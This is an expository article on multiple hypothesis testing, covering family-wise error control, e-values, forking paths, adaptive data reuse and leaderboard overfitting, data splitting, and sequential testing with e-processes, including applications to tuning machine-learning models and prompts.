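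Besides valid p-values, the method requires that shuffling leave the distribution of the data unchanged when there are no effects. The usual proof of strong control also requires "subset pivotality", which means that the p-values of the true nulls have the same joint distribution whether or not the other nulls are true. With shuffling, this condition could fail if, for example, a treatment changed the correlation between two outcomes without changing the average of either.

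In genetics, resampling changes the threshold more than it changes the sample size needed. Dudbridge and Gusnanto took genetic data from 2,989 British people in two control groups. They randomly labelled half of them "cases", tested 359,491 variants and recorded the smallest p-value, repeating this 10,000 times. In 5% of the runs, the smallest p-value was below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is the Bonferroni cut-off for 227,838 tests. Correlation between the variants therefore reduced the effective number of tests by 37%. By the formula for n, this reduces the sample size needed by only about 3%.

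Estimating the number of independent tests can be more worthwhile when many variants are near-duplicates. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* estimates that 7.5 million variants amount to 431,896 independent tests. Correcting for that number instead of all 7.5 million needs about 14% less data. But if the estimate is too low, the correction is too weak. Dudbridge and Gusnanto also tried a quick formula based on the correlations between variants, and it gave 33,279 tests instead of 227,838. A cut-off based on 33,279 tests would have allowed far too many false positives.

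When the test statistics are jointly normal and every pair is equally correlated, the analyst may not need to estimate the correlation. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026) gives a modified Bonferroni correction for this case and proves that it controls the family-wise error rate. Similarity between machine-learning models can also tighten the union bound.

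### Weights and order

An analyst who expects some effects more than others can give those tests larger shares of α. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 tests and divides half of α equally among ten favourites and the other half equally among the remaining 990. Each favourite gets a level of 0.0025, which is 50 times what it would get under an equal split, and each of the others gets about half of what it would get. If each test would have 80% power under an equal split, this division raises power to 97% for the favourites and lowers it to 75% for the rest.

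Because power depends on the logarithm of the significance level, giving more weight to a few hypotheses raises power a lot when the analyst has good reasons for choosing them, and lowers it only a little when the choice is bad. Weighting does not help when all the hypotheses look equally likely.

The analyst can also decide in advance how to reassign a hypothesis's share of α if that hypothesis is rejected. In a trial with two outcomes, the main one can be tested at the full 0.05, and if that test is significant, the same 0.05 can then be used for the secondary one. Neither test then needs a stricter threshold, but the secondary outcome can't be tested if the result for the main one isn't significant. Holm's method is another such plan, in which the share of each rejected hypothesis is divided equally among those that remain.

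### E-values

Recent work replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose mean is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches 1/α under the null is at most α, so an analyst with α = 0.05 can reject the null when the e-value is 20 or more.

E-values are useful for multiple testing because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other. Hartog and Lei (2025) study methods that use this fact in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*. In the simplest, e-Holm, the analyst rejects a hypothesis if every subset of the list that contains it has an average e-value of at least 1/α. One of these subsets consists of exactly the true nulls, so a false positive can occur only if the average in that subset reaches 1/α, which happens with probability at most α.

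With two e-values of 30 and 25, every subset has an average of at least 25, so e-Holm rejects both hypotheses. If the analyst instead converted them to the p-values 1/30 and 1/25, both would exceed the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.025, so neither Bonferroni nor Holm would reject anything.

E-values also let the analyst choose α after seeing the data and still have a form of error control. Suppose an analysis scores 1/α if it contains a false positive and 0 if it does not. Hartog and Lei prove that the average score is at most 1 even if α depends on the data. If α is fixed, this means that the probability of any false positive is at most α, which is the usual limit on the family-wise error rate. Holm's method with ordinary p-values does not guarantee an average score of at most 1 when α depends on the data.

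For an ordinary study with a fixed sample size, these advantages seldom justify switching to e-values. Hartog and Lei note that the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values in such studies, and that the better way of combining e-values generally does not make up for this loss of power. One simple conversion from a p-value, e = 1/(2√p), reaches 20 only when p is 0.000625 or less. E-values are more useful when data arrive over time and the analyst wants to be able to stop at any point.

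### Should researchers correct at all?

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers need no adjustment for multiple comparisons. He thought that researchers who routinely correct treat chance as the default explanation for everything in a dataset, whereas scientists assume that nature has regularities to find. Reducing false positives also means missing more real effects, and Rothman thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

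Thomas Perneger made a related case in the *British Medical Journal* in 1998. He objected that the Bonferroni method tests whether all the null hypotheses are true at once, which researchers rarely care about. He also found it strange that the meaning of one comparison should depend on how many others the researchers made. He recommended that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why.

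Perneger's first objection applies to a test of whether there is any effect at all, but not to the Bonferroni correction as a whole. The correction tests each hypothesis separately, and its guarantee holds whichever of the others are true. His recommendation has more merit. Readers can apply a correction themselves, but only if the paper reports every test the researchers ran.

Rothman's argument depends on how often the hypotheses are true, and in genetics real effects can be rare. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* reports that early genetic studies used ordinary significance thresholds and had a low replication rate. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium chose its threshold by assuming odds of 1 to 100,000 that a given region was linked to a disease, and 50% power to detect a link. Under those assumptions, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 10,000 false positives for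 each true positive. The consortium wanted ten true positives for each false one, which requires a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. It reported 21 associations, and other researchers have replicated virtually all of them.

The right cut-off can also depend on what society wants from research. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) considers a planner who wants to encourage useful studies but limit the harm from wrong conclusions. When a study covers several treatments or groups of people, the model supports testing each one separately, without a universal penalty. This is a reason to fit the error limit to the decision, but the chance of a false positive among 20 true nulls is still 64%.

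### What counts as the family

Perneger's complaint about the number of other comparisons is harder to answer, because no theorem determines which tests belong together. In the Doppler ultrasound trial, the p-value of 0.006 would be significant in a family of eight tests but not in a family of nine. Researchers could avoid the correction by publishing each test in a separate paper or, at the other extreme, correct for every test they run in their careers.

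One reasonable answer is to count all the results from which the researchers would choose what to report or act on. Dudbridge and Gusnanto argue that this can include tests nobody ran. They imagine a researcher who picks one genetic variant at random, tests it, and gets a p-value of 0.05. A single test needs no correction, but announcing a discovery would be absurd because there was almost no reason to expect one. They argue that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, whichever variants a study measures. Extrapolating from their data, they estimated it at 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

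The family can also include fewer than all the tests. Schultzberg considers an experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails. An improvement in either success metric can justify a launch, so a false positive on either could cause a mistaken launch, and each needs a level of 0.025. The change has to pass every guardrail, so if it harms one, a mistaken launch requires an error on that guardrail's test, however many others there are. Correcting for all 12 metrics would reduce the level for each success metric to about 0.004 for no benefit.

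Disagreements about which tests belong in the family matter less for planning the sample than for interpreting a borderline result. Doubling the family from 20 tests to 40 requires about 11% more data, and doubling it from one million to two million requires about 4% more. But the size of the family can decide whether a borderline result counts as significant, so researchers should define the family before collecting the data.

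### A weaker promise

Researchers who find the family-wise error rate too strict can limit the false discovery rate instead. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, compares the i-th smallest p-value with iα/k. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this cut-off, then rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. For the five p-values in Hemerik's exercise, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the method rejects three hypotheses, compared with two for Holm and one for Bonferroni. The method's standard guarantee requires independent tests or a suitable form of positive dependence. It also requires valid p-values, so the method does not remove the need for fixed tests.

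Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% allows more discoveries, but the chance of at least one false positive can be well above 5%. It was about 9% in Schultzberg's simulations with one strong real effect among ten to 1,000 hypotheses. Once the method has rejected the null hypothesis for the real effect, it compares the next p-value with 2α/k, so the chance of at least one false positive is close to 2α.

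Simply Statistics' *Lowering the GWAS threshold would save millions of dollars* (2017) recommends this trade for genome studies of inherited traits. The post argues that it makes little sense to insist on a 95% chance of no false positives, since some variants must affect such a trait. It suggests a false discovery rate of 5%, 10% or even 25%, which would allow smaller and cheaper studies. The trade works best when researchers can check the candidates in a second study before relying on them.

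Schultzberg argues for the stricter standard in product testing, where each false positive can lead a team to build and maintain something useless. He cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from online experiments, which estimated that about 70% of the null hypotheses were true. With that many true nulls, even single tests at the 5% level had a false discovery rate of 18–25%.

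## Why does the guarantee fail when tests are chosen after seeing results?

The Bonferroni correction relies on valid p-values. For a fixed test with a true null hypothesis and a continuous test statistic, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the analyst uses the same data to pick the hypothesis, small p-values can become much more common.

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in 20 equally large groups of patients, and the drug has no effect in any of them. After the 20 planned tests, the drug looks slightly better than the placebo in about ten groups by chance. The analyst thinks these patients respond to the drug, so he pools their groups and runs a twenty-first test using the same data. Because every pooled difference favours the drug, the typical p-value is about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a test fixed in advance. Correcting for 21 tests gives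 a cut-off of 0.05/21 = 0.0024. When the drug has no effect, a test fixed in advance would fall below this cut-off 0.24% of the time, but the pooled test does so about 21% of the time.

The correction fails because dividing α by 21, the number of tests actually run, ignores the tests that the analyst would have run on other samples. There are more than a million ways (2²⁰ − 1) to pool some or all of 20 groups, and the data determined which one the analyst tested. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) points out that the number of possible tests can grow exponentially, since every yes-or-no result that guides the analysis can double it.

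Looking at the data does not invalidate the p-value if what the analyst sees is unrelated to the result of the test. If the analyst had pooled the groups with the oldest patients, without using any outcomes, the p-value would still be valid.

### Forking paths

The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write such a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ is the researcher's choices, such as which people to exclude and which groups to compare. Because φ depends on y, different data would have led to a different test. They distinguish this from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. They think fishing is uncommon, and that researchers who run a single data-dependent test believe they have nothing to correct for.

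In their hypothetical example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. If only men show the pattern, the researcher can argue that men are more ideological, and if only women show it, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and what to do with independents. Each choice can be reasonable, and one hypothesis can lead to many tests.

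One of Gelman and Loken's real cases is a study of men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, and their opposition to economic redistribution. The researchers found no significant overall link but reported a stronger one among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this difference became significant only after they dropped two survey questions that correlated poorly with the rest. These decisions may make perfect sense, as Gelman and Loken accept, but the data clearly influenced them. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, sees little difference between the two kinds of choice, because either can change which test the researcher runs.

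The psychologist Daryl Bem rejected this criticism of his experiments on extrasensory perception. In one of them, 100 students guessed which side of a screen an image would appear on, and they beat chance for erotic images but not for others. Bem and two colleagues replied that earlier research had suggested the hypothesis about erotic images, so they had not found it by exploring the data. Gelman and Loken do not dispute this, but they answer that the theory would also have fitted other results. If the students had done significantly worse than chance on erotic images, for example, the researchers could have concluded that arousal interfered with extrasensory perception.

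A p-value depends on what would happen in other possible samples, so anyone who reports one has to consider how they would have analysed those samples. That is why it can be fair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never had. The argument is limited because nobody can observe those analyses, so Gelman and Loken cannot calculate the true error rate of any study they discuss. They also accept that multiplicity matters much less when effects are large and measurements are precise.

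### Freedman's simulation

In a simulation, the analyst follows a known rule, so the error can be measured. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible predictors, and fitted a regression that used all 50. He then kept only the predictors that were significant at the 25% level and fitted a second regression to the same data. Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times, with these average results:

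| | All 50 predictors | Predictors kept after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The F-test checks whether a set of predictors explains more of the variation in the outcome than the same number of random predictors would. Fifty random predictors explain about half the variation in 100 rows, and the first F-test allows for that. About 12 or 13 predictors pass the screening. The same number chosen without looking at the outcome would explain about 12.5% of the variation, but these explain 31%. The second F-test allows for the number of predictors in the model but not for how Freedman chose them.

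Correcting for all 51 tests (50 on single predictors and the final F-test) would not solve the problem. With 12 predictors and 100 rows, a p-value of 0.05/51 corresponds to an F-statistic of about 3.1, and the average F-statistic in the reruns was higher.

This two-step procedure is common in research. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who wants to explain blood pressure using hundreds of diet measurements. The analyst keeps the foods that correlate with blood pressure, then reports an F-test for those foods.

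Screening also distorts estimates. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated 40 rows of data with 20 random predictors and used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors according to their p-values. With a cut-off of 0.15, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.05, they would never contain it, because a predictor would stay in the model only if its interval excluded zero. Selection can also inflate real effects. In another simulation, a predictor with a true effect of 0.05 had an average estimate of 0.168 when the procedure selected it.

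### A majority vote of random guessers

A simpler example shows how the error grows with the number of queries. An analyst has n data points, each labelled 0 or 1, and k guessers. Each guesser is a rule that labels every possible data point by tossing a fair coin, so its true accuracy is 1/2. The analyst asks for each guesser's accuracy on the n points and uses the answers to build one classifier.

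1. A guesser's measured accuracy is an average of n coin tosses. It is about 1/2 + Z/(2√n), where Z is a standard normal variable.
2. The analyst reverses the predictions of every guesser that scores below 1/2. Each measured accuracy is then 1/2 + |Z|/(2√n). The mean of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the guessers now average 1/2 + 0.40/√n.
3. For each data point, the analyst takes a majority vote. The number of correct votes is on average 0.40·k/√n above k/2, and its standard deviation is about √k/2. The average lead is therefore 0.80·√(k/n) standard deviations.
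4. The vote is correct when more than half the guessers are correct, which has probability Φ(0.80·√(k/n)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Near zero, Φ(x) is about 1/2 + 0.40x, so the measured accuracy is about 1/2 + 0.32·√(k/n).

With 500 guessers and 10,000 data points, the guessers average only 50.4% after the reversals, but their majority vote scores about 57%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the labels of these 10,000 points don't help predict how the guessers will do on new ones.

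If the analyst had fixed all 501 classifiers in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would put every score within 2.2 percentage points of its true value, with 95% probability. The majority vote's score is off by 7.1 points. The largest error for k fixed queries is of order √(log k/n), while the majority vote's error is of order √(k/n). The table shows how this affects the sample size needed for a tolerance of 0.1.

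| Queries, k | Data points that suffice if all queries are fixed | Data points at which the majority vote is still off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 | about 990 |
| 1,000 | 530 | about 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | about 9.9 million |

Only the last query, the majority vote, is adaptive. The analyst could choose all k guessers in advance and ask about them in any order, so those queries form one round and the majority vote forms a second. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this one extra round is enough to replace log k with k in the error. The paper also gives an upper bound of the same order for suitably rounded answers.

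If answers are not rounded, two queries can make the guarantee fail completely. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes a first query whose answer encodes the dataset in its later digits. The analyst then asks for the average of a function that is 1 on those data points and 0 everywhere else. The sample average is 1, but in a large and varied population the true average is close to 0.

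The majority vote needs much less information, since the analyst uses only whether each score is above or below one half. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that a similar attack still gains an advantage of order √(k/n) when a leaderboard rounds its scores to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 data points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports an experiment with 1,000 labels in which about 1,000 submissions raised the score from 0.5 to 0.8, close to the 0.79 given by the formula in step 4.

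The attack gets weaker as the number of possible labels grows. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give an attack for m classes with an advantage of order √(k/n)/m. They also prove that no attack can do better than order √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors, when k is below n/m.

A version of the attack works on benchmarks for language models. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, built "routers" that send each question at random to one of two existing models. They submitted thousands of routers to simulated leaderboards for four benchmarks, then combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router. Only this final router depended on the feedback. When the leaderboard published a score only if it set a new overall record, the final router came first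 on the reused questions in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard published each router's task-by-task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The final router never came first on held-out questions. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

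### Why a holdout, cross-validation or the bootstrap does not help

In the majority-vote example, the n data points could be a holdout that the analyst never sees, because the analyst needs only the scores. Each of the first k scores is valid because the guessers do not depend on the holdout. The final classifier depends on the holdout through those scores, so its score is not valid. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, conclude that researchers can use an ordinary holdout only once. A second hypothesis that takes the first result into account needs new data.

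Cross-validation divides the data into parts, often five or ten. It trains a model on all but one part, scores it on the part left out, repeats this for each part and averages the scores. The random guessers need no training, so with equal parts each one's cross-validated score is the same as its score on all n points. If the analyst reverses guessers based on those scores and then cross-validates the majority vote, the score is again 57%. Cross-validation gives the correct 50% if it repeats the whole procedure, including the reversals, without using the part left out. This works for a rule that a computer can rerun, but not for a judgement the analyst makes after studying the results for a week. It also stops working if the analyst uses the new score to change the procedure.

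The bootstrap draws many samples of size n from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates a statistic on each. The spread of the results estimates the statistic's sampling error. For the majority vote, the bootstrap scores would centre on 57%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. A 95% interval would run from about 56% to 58% and exclude the true value of 50%, because the bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population, and the classifier is right 57% of the time in this sample.

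### Preregistration

Researchers can keep the fixed-list guarantee by preregistering, which means committing to the full plan for collecting and analysing the data before they begin. The plan must cover the choices that create forking paths, such as which participants to exclude and how to score a survey. It can include conditional rules, such as dropping a survey question that correlates poorly with the others, as long as k counts every test the rules could lead to. The Bonferroni proof then applies because the tests are fixed. The list of tests can be long, since at 80% power, 1,000 tests need only about 60% more data than 20.

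Under preregistration, analysts cannot claim the guarantee for testing an idea on the data that suggested it. An analyst who notices a possible benefit among women over 75 can report it only as a suggestion for another study. Nakkiran and Błasiok note that critics blame preregistration for slowing science down. Hardt considers it generally too restrictive for complex analyses, where each step depends on the results of the last. A developer tuning a model, for instance, cannot list every version in advance, because the results of one version suggest the next.

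Preregistering a test may not protect researchers either if other people have already used the data. Dwork and colleagues point out that many studies now share the same datasets and depend on one another's results. If a published finding from the same data suggested the new hypothesis, the data influenced the choice of test, even if the researchers who preregistered it have never opened the file.

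## What if every new test gets fresh data?

The Bonferroni proof fails for adaptive tests at only one step, which limits each true null's error probability to its share of α. Using fresh data for each new test makes that step valid again. Suppose an analyst notices a possible benefit among women over 75 and then tests it on newly recruited patients. The p-value is valid because the new patients had no influence on the choice of hypothesis. The analyst can use that result to think of another hypothesis, recruit more patients to test it, and repeat the process as long as new patients are available.

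### The proof for adaptive tests

A p-value is conditionally valid if, under a true null hypothesis, its probability of being at or below c is at most c for any c, even given everything the analyst saw before running the test. Before test i, the analyst can use anything seen so far to choose the hypothesis and its level αᵢ. The only restriction is that the levels never add up to more than α.

1. Once the analyst has chosen hypothesis i, it is either true or false. If it is false, the test cannot give a false positive. If it is true, conditional validity limits the probability of one to αᵢ.
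2. Averaged over everything the analyst might have seen by then, the probability of a false positive on test i is therefore at most the average of αᵢ.
3. By the union bound, the probability of any false positive is at most the sum of these averages. That sum is the average of α₁ + α₂ + …, which is at most α.

This method doesn't use the total number of tests, so the sequence can be endless. Statisticians call it alpha-spending, and *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits it to Foster and Stine (2008). If the hypotheses and levels are fixed in advance, the p-values can depend on each other in any way, as in the ordinary Bonferroni correction. If the hypotheses are chosen along the way, the p-values must also be conditionally valid.

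*Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) gives the example of a project, begun in 2011, to study 20,000 strains of mice, each with a gene switched off. The project's list of hypotheses grows as data on new strains arrive. For such sequences, the paper uses a level for the ith test proportional to 1/i², so that αᵢ = 6α/(π²i²). With α = 0.05, the first test gets a level of 0.03, the tenth 0.0003 and the thousandth 3 × 10⁻⁸.

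At 80% power, that thousandth test needs about 1.7 times as much data as it would in a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. If the levels halved with each test, it would need about 60 times as much. The data required grows with the logarithm of 1/αᵢ, so an analyst can realistically collect enough data for levels that shrink like 1/i² but not for levels that shrink exponentially.

Late hypotheses still face the strictest thresholds, which *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes as the main weakness of alpha-spending. One remedy is to pass the level of each rejected hypothesis on to later ones, but Tian and Ramdas found that this adds almost no power when real effects are scattered through the sequence. Their stronger method, ADDIS-Spending, uses up the error allowance only on tests with middling p-values, because very small p-values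 probably come from real effects and very large ones would not have led to a rejection. The method requires p-values that are independent, or that depend only on others nearby in the sequence.

A researcher who is willing to stop at the first test that fails to reject needs no correction. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) gives this rule for hypotheses in a fixed order: reject each one at the full level α as long as every earlier one was rejected. With fresh data, the rule also works for hypotheses that the researcher thinks of along the way. Conditional validity limits the chance of rejecting the first true null tested to α, and if that null is not rejected, testing stops without a false positive. But one missed effect also ends the programme. With 80% power per test, a researcher whose hypotheses are all correct has only an 11% chance of rejecting ten nulls in a row.

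### What splitting costs

Analysts who cannot collect new data for each query can still get fresh data by splitting their dataset at random into k parts and using a new part for each query. Each answer then comes from data that played no role in choosing the query, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. If each query may fail with probability β/k, each part needs as many points as it would take to answer a fixed list of k queries, and the whole dataset needs k times as many.

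| Queries, k | Data points for a fixed list | Data points with a fresh part for each query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 |

With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, 1,000 fixed queries can all share the same 530 points. Using fresh data for each of 1,000 adaptive queries takes 1,000 times as many points, or 530,000. With that much data, an analyst with a fixed list could answer all 1,000 queries to within about 0.003.

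The table assumes that the analyst knows k at the start. An analyst who does not know k can divide β among the queries as alpha-spending divides α among tests, allowing query i a failure probability of 6β/(π²i²) and taking a fresh part of the data large enough to meet it. The parts grow from 210 points for the first query to 900 for the thousandth, and the first 1,000 queries use about 800,000 points.

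Splitting takes far fewer points when the queries come in a few rounds, because all the queries in a round can share one part. The majority vote of 1,000 random guessers takes two rounds, so two parts of 530 points, or 1,060 in total, guarantee every answer to within 0.1. If the analyst reuses a single dataset for both rounds, the vote's score is still off by 0.1 with about 9,900 points. Splitting for ten rounds of 100 queries each would take 5,300 points.

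The analyst has to know where each round ends, though, and as Smith points out, everyone who shares the data has to agree on how to divide it, which is difficult when several research groups have had the same file for years. Even so, splitting competes well with more elaborate methods. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, use it as their baseline and find that the proven bounds for adding noise beat it only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large.

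### Exploring on one half, testing on the other

The simplest use of data splitting has one adaptive step. The analyst explores half the data freely, picks the most promising hypothesis and tests it on the other half at the full level α. This test needs no correction, but it uses only half the data.

A single test needs 7.85 units of data for 80% power at α = 0.05, where a unit is (σ/δ)² points. Exploring on one half of the data and testing on the other therefore needs 15.7 units in total. A Bonferroni correction on all the data needs more than that once there are about 28 candidates. With 1,000 candidates it needs 24.0 units, so splitting would use 35% less data.

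This calculation assumes that the analyst always picks the right hypothesis during exploration. But exploration uses only half the data, and the real effect has to stand out from the strongest chance result among the false candidates. Suppose there are 100 candidates, one of them real, and the dataset is just large enough to give the second half 80% power. An analyst who picks the candidate with the largest test statistic in the first half will pick the real one only about 52% of the time. The chance of finding the effect is therefore 0.52 × 0.80, or about 42%. The Bonferroni correction on all the data finds it 68% of the time.

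The statistician D. R. Cox analysed this trade-off in a 1975 note on data-splitting, which Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, recalculates and extends. Cox imagined m populations with the same known variance, only one of which has a mean above zero. The analyst uses part of each sample to find the population with the largest average and tests that population on the rest. The alternative is to test the largest average in the full data, with an exact correction for having picked the largest of m. For ten populations and a significance level of 0.01, Cox obtained these probabilities of choosing the right population and getting a significant result:

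| True mean, in standard errors of the full sample | 40% of the data for exploring, 60% for testing | All the data, with exact correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

Splitting the data does worse in every row of the table. But Cox found it about 80% efficient, which he considered a modest loss for a method that lets the analyst explore without restrictions.

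Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, give a general argument against splitting. They consider the "universe" of all hypotheses that the analyst might have selected. They point out that for any method that selects first and tests afterwards, there is a method on the full universe that rejects at least as many hypotheses with the same error control. The proof is one line, because the split method is itself a method on the universe, so the result doesn't guarantee any extra rejections. Using it also requires knowing the universe. If an analyst explored freely, the universe includes every hypothesis they would have thought of after seeing different data, which nobody can list. Splitting is most useful in this case because it doesn't require a list.

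Splitting can also do better than Bonferroni when the candidates are known, if many of them are easy to rule out. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) compares the two approaches for 100 outcomes and finds that Bonferroni does better in randomised trials and splitting does better in observational studies. Researchers in observational studies often calculate p-values under a worst-case assumption about hidden differences between treated and untreated people. This pushes the p-values of outcomes the treatment doesn't affect towards 1. A small planning sample can screen those outcomes out, while Bonferroni still corrects for them.

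Whether splitting the data improves on Bonferroni depends on how carefully the outcomes are screened. *Planning for gold* (2024) simulated 20 outcomes, five of them affected by the treatment, and set aside 20% of the data for planning. A well-designed split had a power of 0.648, compared with 0.583 for Bonferroni on all the data and 0.275 for a naive split.

The two halves can also swap roles. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) describes a method that uses each half to choose a hypothesis, then tests it on the other half at level α/2. Each p-value is valid given the half used to choose its hypothesis, so the union bound for two tests keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. If an analyst explored the first half and then chose freely from the second, the first half would influence the choice of a hypothesis that is later tested on it. Cross-screening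 therefore requires a fixed selection rule or two analysts who work separately.

Cox himself objected that the split is random, so two people who analyse the same data in the same way can reach different conclusions. Vovk split each of ten simulated datasets 100 times and found that, for effects of moderate size, significance often depended on the split. He proposes replacing the p-values with e-values, which the analyst can average over many random splits to remove almost all the randomness.

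### When results direct the data collection

So far, the analyst has used earlier results to choose which hypothesis to test, but has set the amount of data for each test beforehand. Analysts often want to use results to choose the amount of data too. For example, if a prompt for a language model fails half of its first 20 test items, there is little point in running it on 1,000 more.

With ordinary p-values, the false positive rate exceeds the stated level if an analyst tests repeatedly as data arrive and stops at the first significant result. Testing one true null at the 0.05 level after each tenth of the data gives a false positive about 19% of the time. With no limit on the data, testing after every new observation will almost certainly produce a false positive eventually.

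An e-process solves this problem because it is a running total of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the analyst stops. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares this to roulette, where a player who keeps making money on average has shown that the wheel is not fair. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new observation. If the null is true, the bets do not make money on average, however the analyst chooses them from past results.

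For example, the null hypothesis might be that a prompt's error rate is at least 20%. The analyst multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after each correct answer and by 0.6 after each wrong one. At an error rate of 20%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. If the true error rate is 5%, the wealth typically grows by about 6.7% per item and reaches 200 after about 80 items. If it is 50%, the wealth typically falls to about an eighth of its starting value after ten items.

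If the null is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. To see why it holds, suppose the analyst stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The wealth at that point is an e-value, so its mean is at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives the bound. The bound holds for every stopping time at once, so the analyst can check the wealth after each observation.

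With k hypotheses, the analyst rejects any whose wealth reaches k/α. The wealth of each true null reaches this threshold with probability at most α/k, so the union bound again keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. In the example, with 20 prompts and α = 0.1, the threshold is 200. The analyst can also use past results to choose which hypothesis gets the next observation. This preserves the guarantee because a hypothesis that gets no data keeps the same wealth, and under a true null the next bet multiplies wealth by at most 1 on average, given everything seen so far. The analyst can add a new hypothesis later, as long as it has its own share of α and its wealth counts only observations collected after the analyst thought of it.

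### Learn then Test and its adaptive version

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses family-wise error control to choose settings for a trained machine-learning model. For each candidate setting, the null hypothesis is that the model's average loss, or risk, exceeds a chosen limit. The method calculates a p-value for each setting on a calibration set, applies a correction such as Bonferroni, and keeps the settings whose nulls are rejected. With probability at least 1 − α, every setting kept meets the limit. The user can then pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same calibration data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

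Angelopoulos and colleagues experimented with a model that lists the objects in a photograph. They chose how confident the model must be in a class before listing it, with the requirement that on average at most 20% of the listed classes are wrong. They used 4,000 calibration images, 1,001 possible thresholds and α = 0.1, so Bonferroni's cut-off is about 0.0001. With p-values from Hoeffding's inequality, a threshold would pass only if its measured risk were at least 3.4 percentage points below the 20% limit. The paper uses a sharper inequality, which makes the margin smaller.

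High thresholds are the safest, so the user can test thresholds from highest to lowest, each at the full level of 0.1, and stop at the first failure. By the same Hoeffding calculation, this halves the required margin to 1.7 points. In another experiment, with 8,000 calibration images and about a million pairs of settings, a more general method of passing on error levels broke the risk limits in 10% of runs, the rate the researchers had allowed. When no natural order exists, the researchers learn one from part of the data and test on the rest.

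Learn then Test fixes in advance how much testing each setting gets. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) replaces its p-values with ones based on e-processes, so that the tester can use earlier results to choose what to test next and whether to stop early. In most rounds, the method tests the unaccepted setting with the most wealth. In the remaining rounds, it picks one at random, in case a good setting had poor early results by chance.

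The first experiment used 20 control policies for a simulated running robot. In each round, one policy ran for one episode. The goal was to find the reliable policies, meaning those whose average reward exceeded 0.57, while keeping the family-wise error rate at or below 10%. After 5,000 rounds, random testing found 32% of the reliable policies on average, while the most strongly adaptive version found 85%.

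The second experiment looked for prompts that kept a small language model's error rate at or below 20%, again with a family-wise error rate of at most 10%. A larger model wrote the candidate prompts. The adaptive method found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, and the non-adaptive one found fewer than 10%.

Both versions use the same e-processes, so these comparisons isolate the benefit of directing the tests. They probably overstate the advantage over the best fixed design, because a researcher who plans to stop after exactly 5,000 rounds doesn't need evidence that is valid at every moment and could use more powerful p-values.

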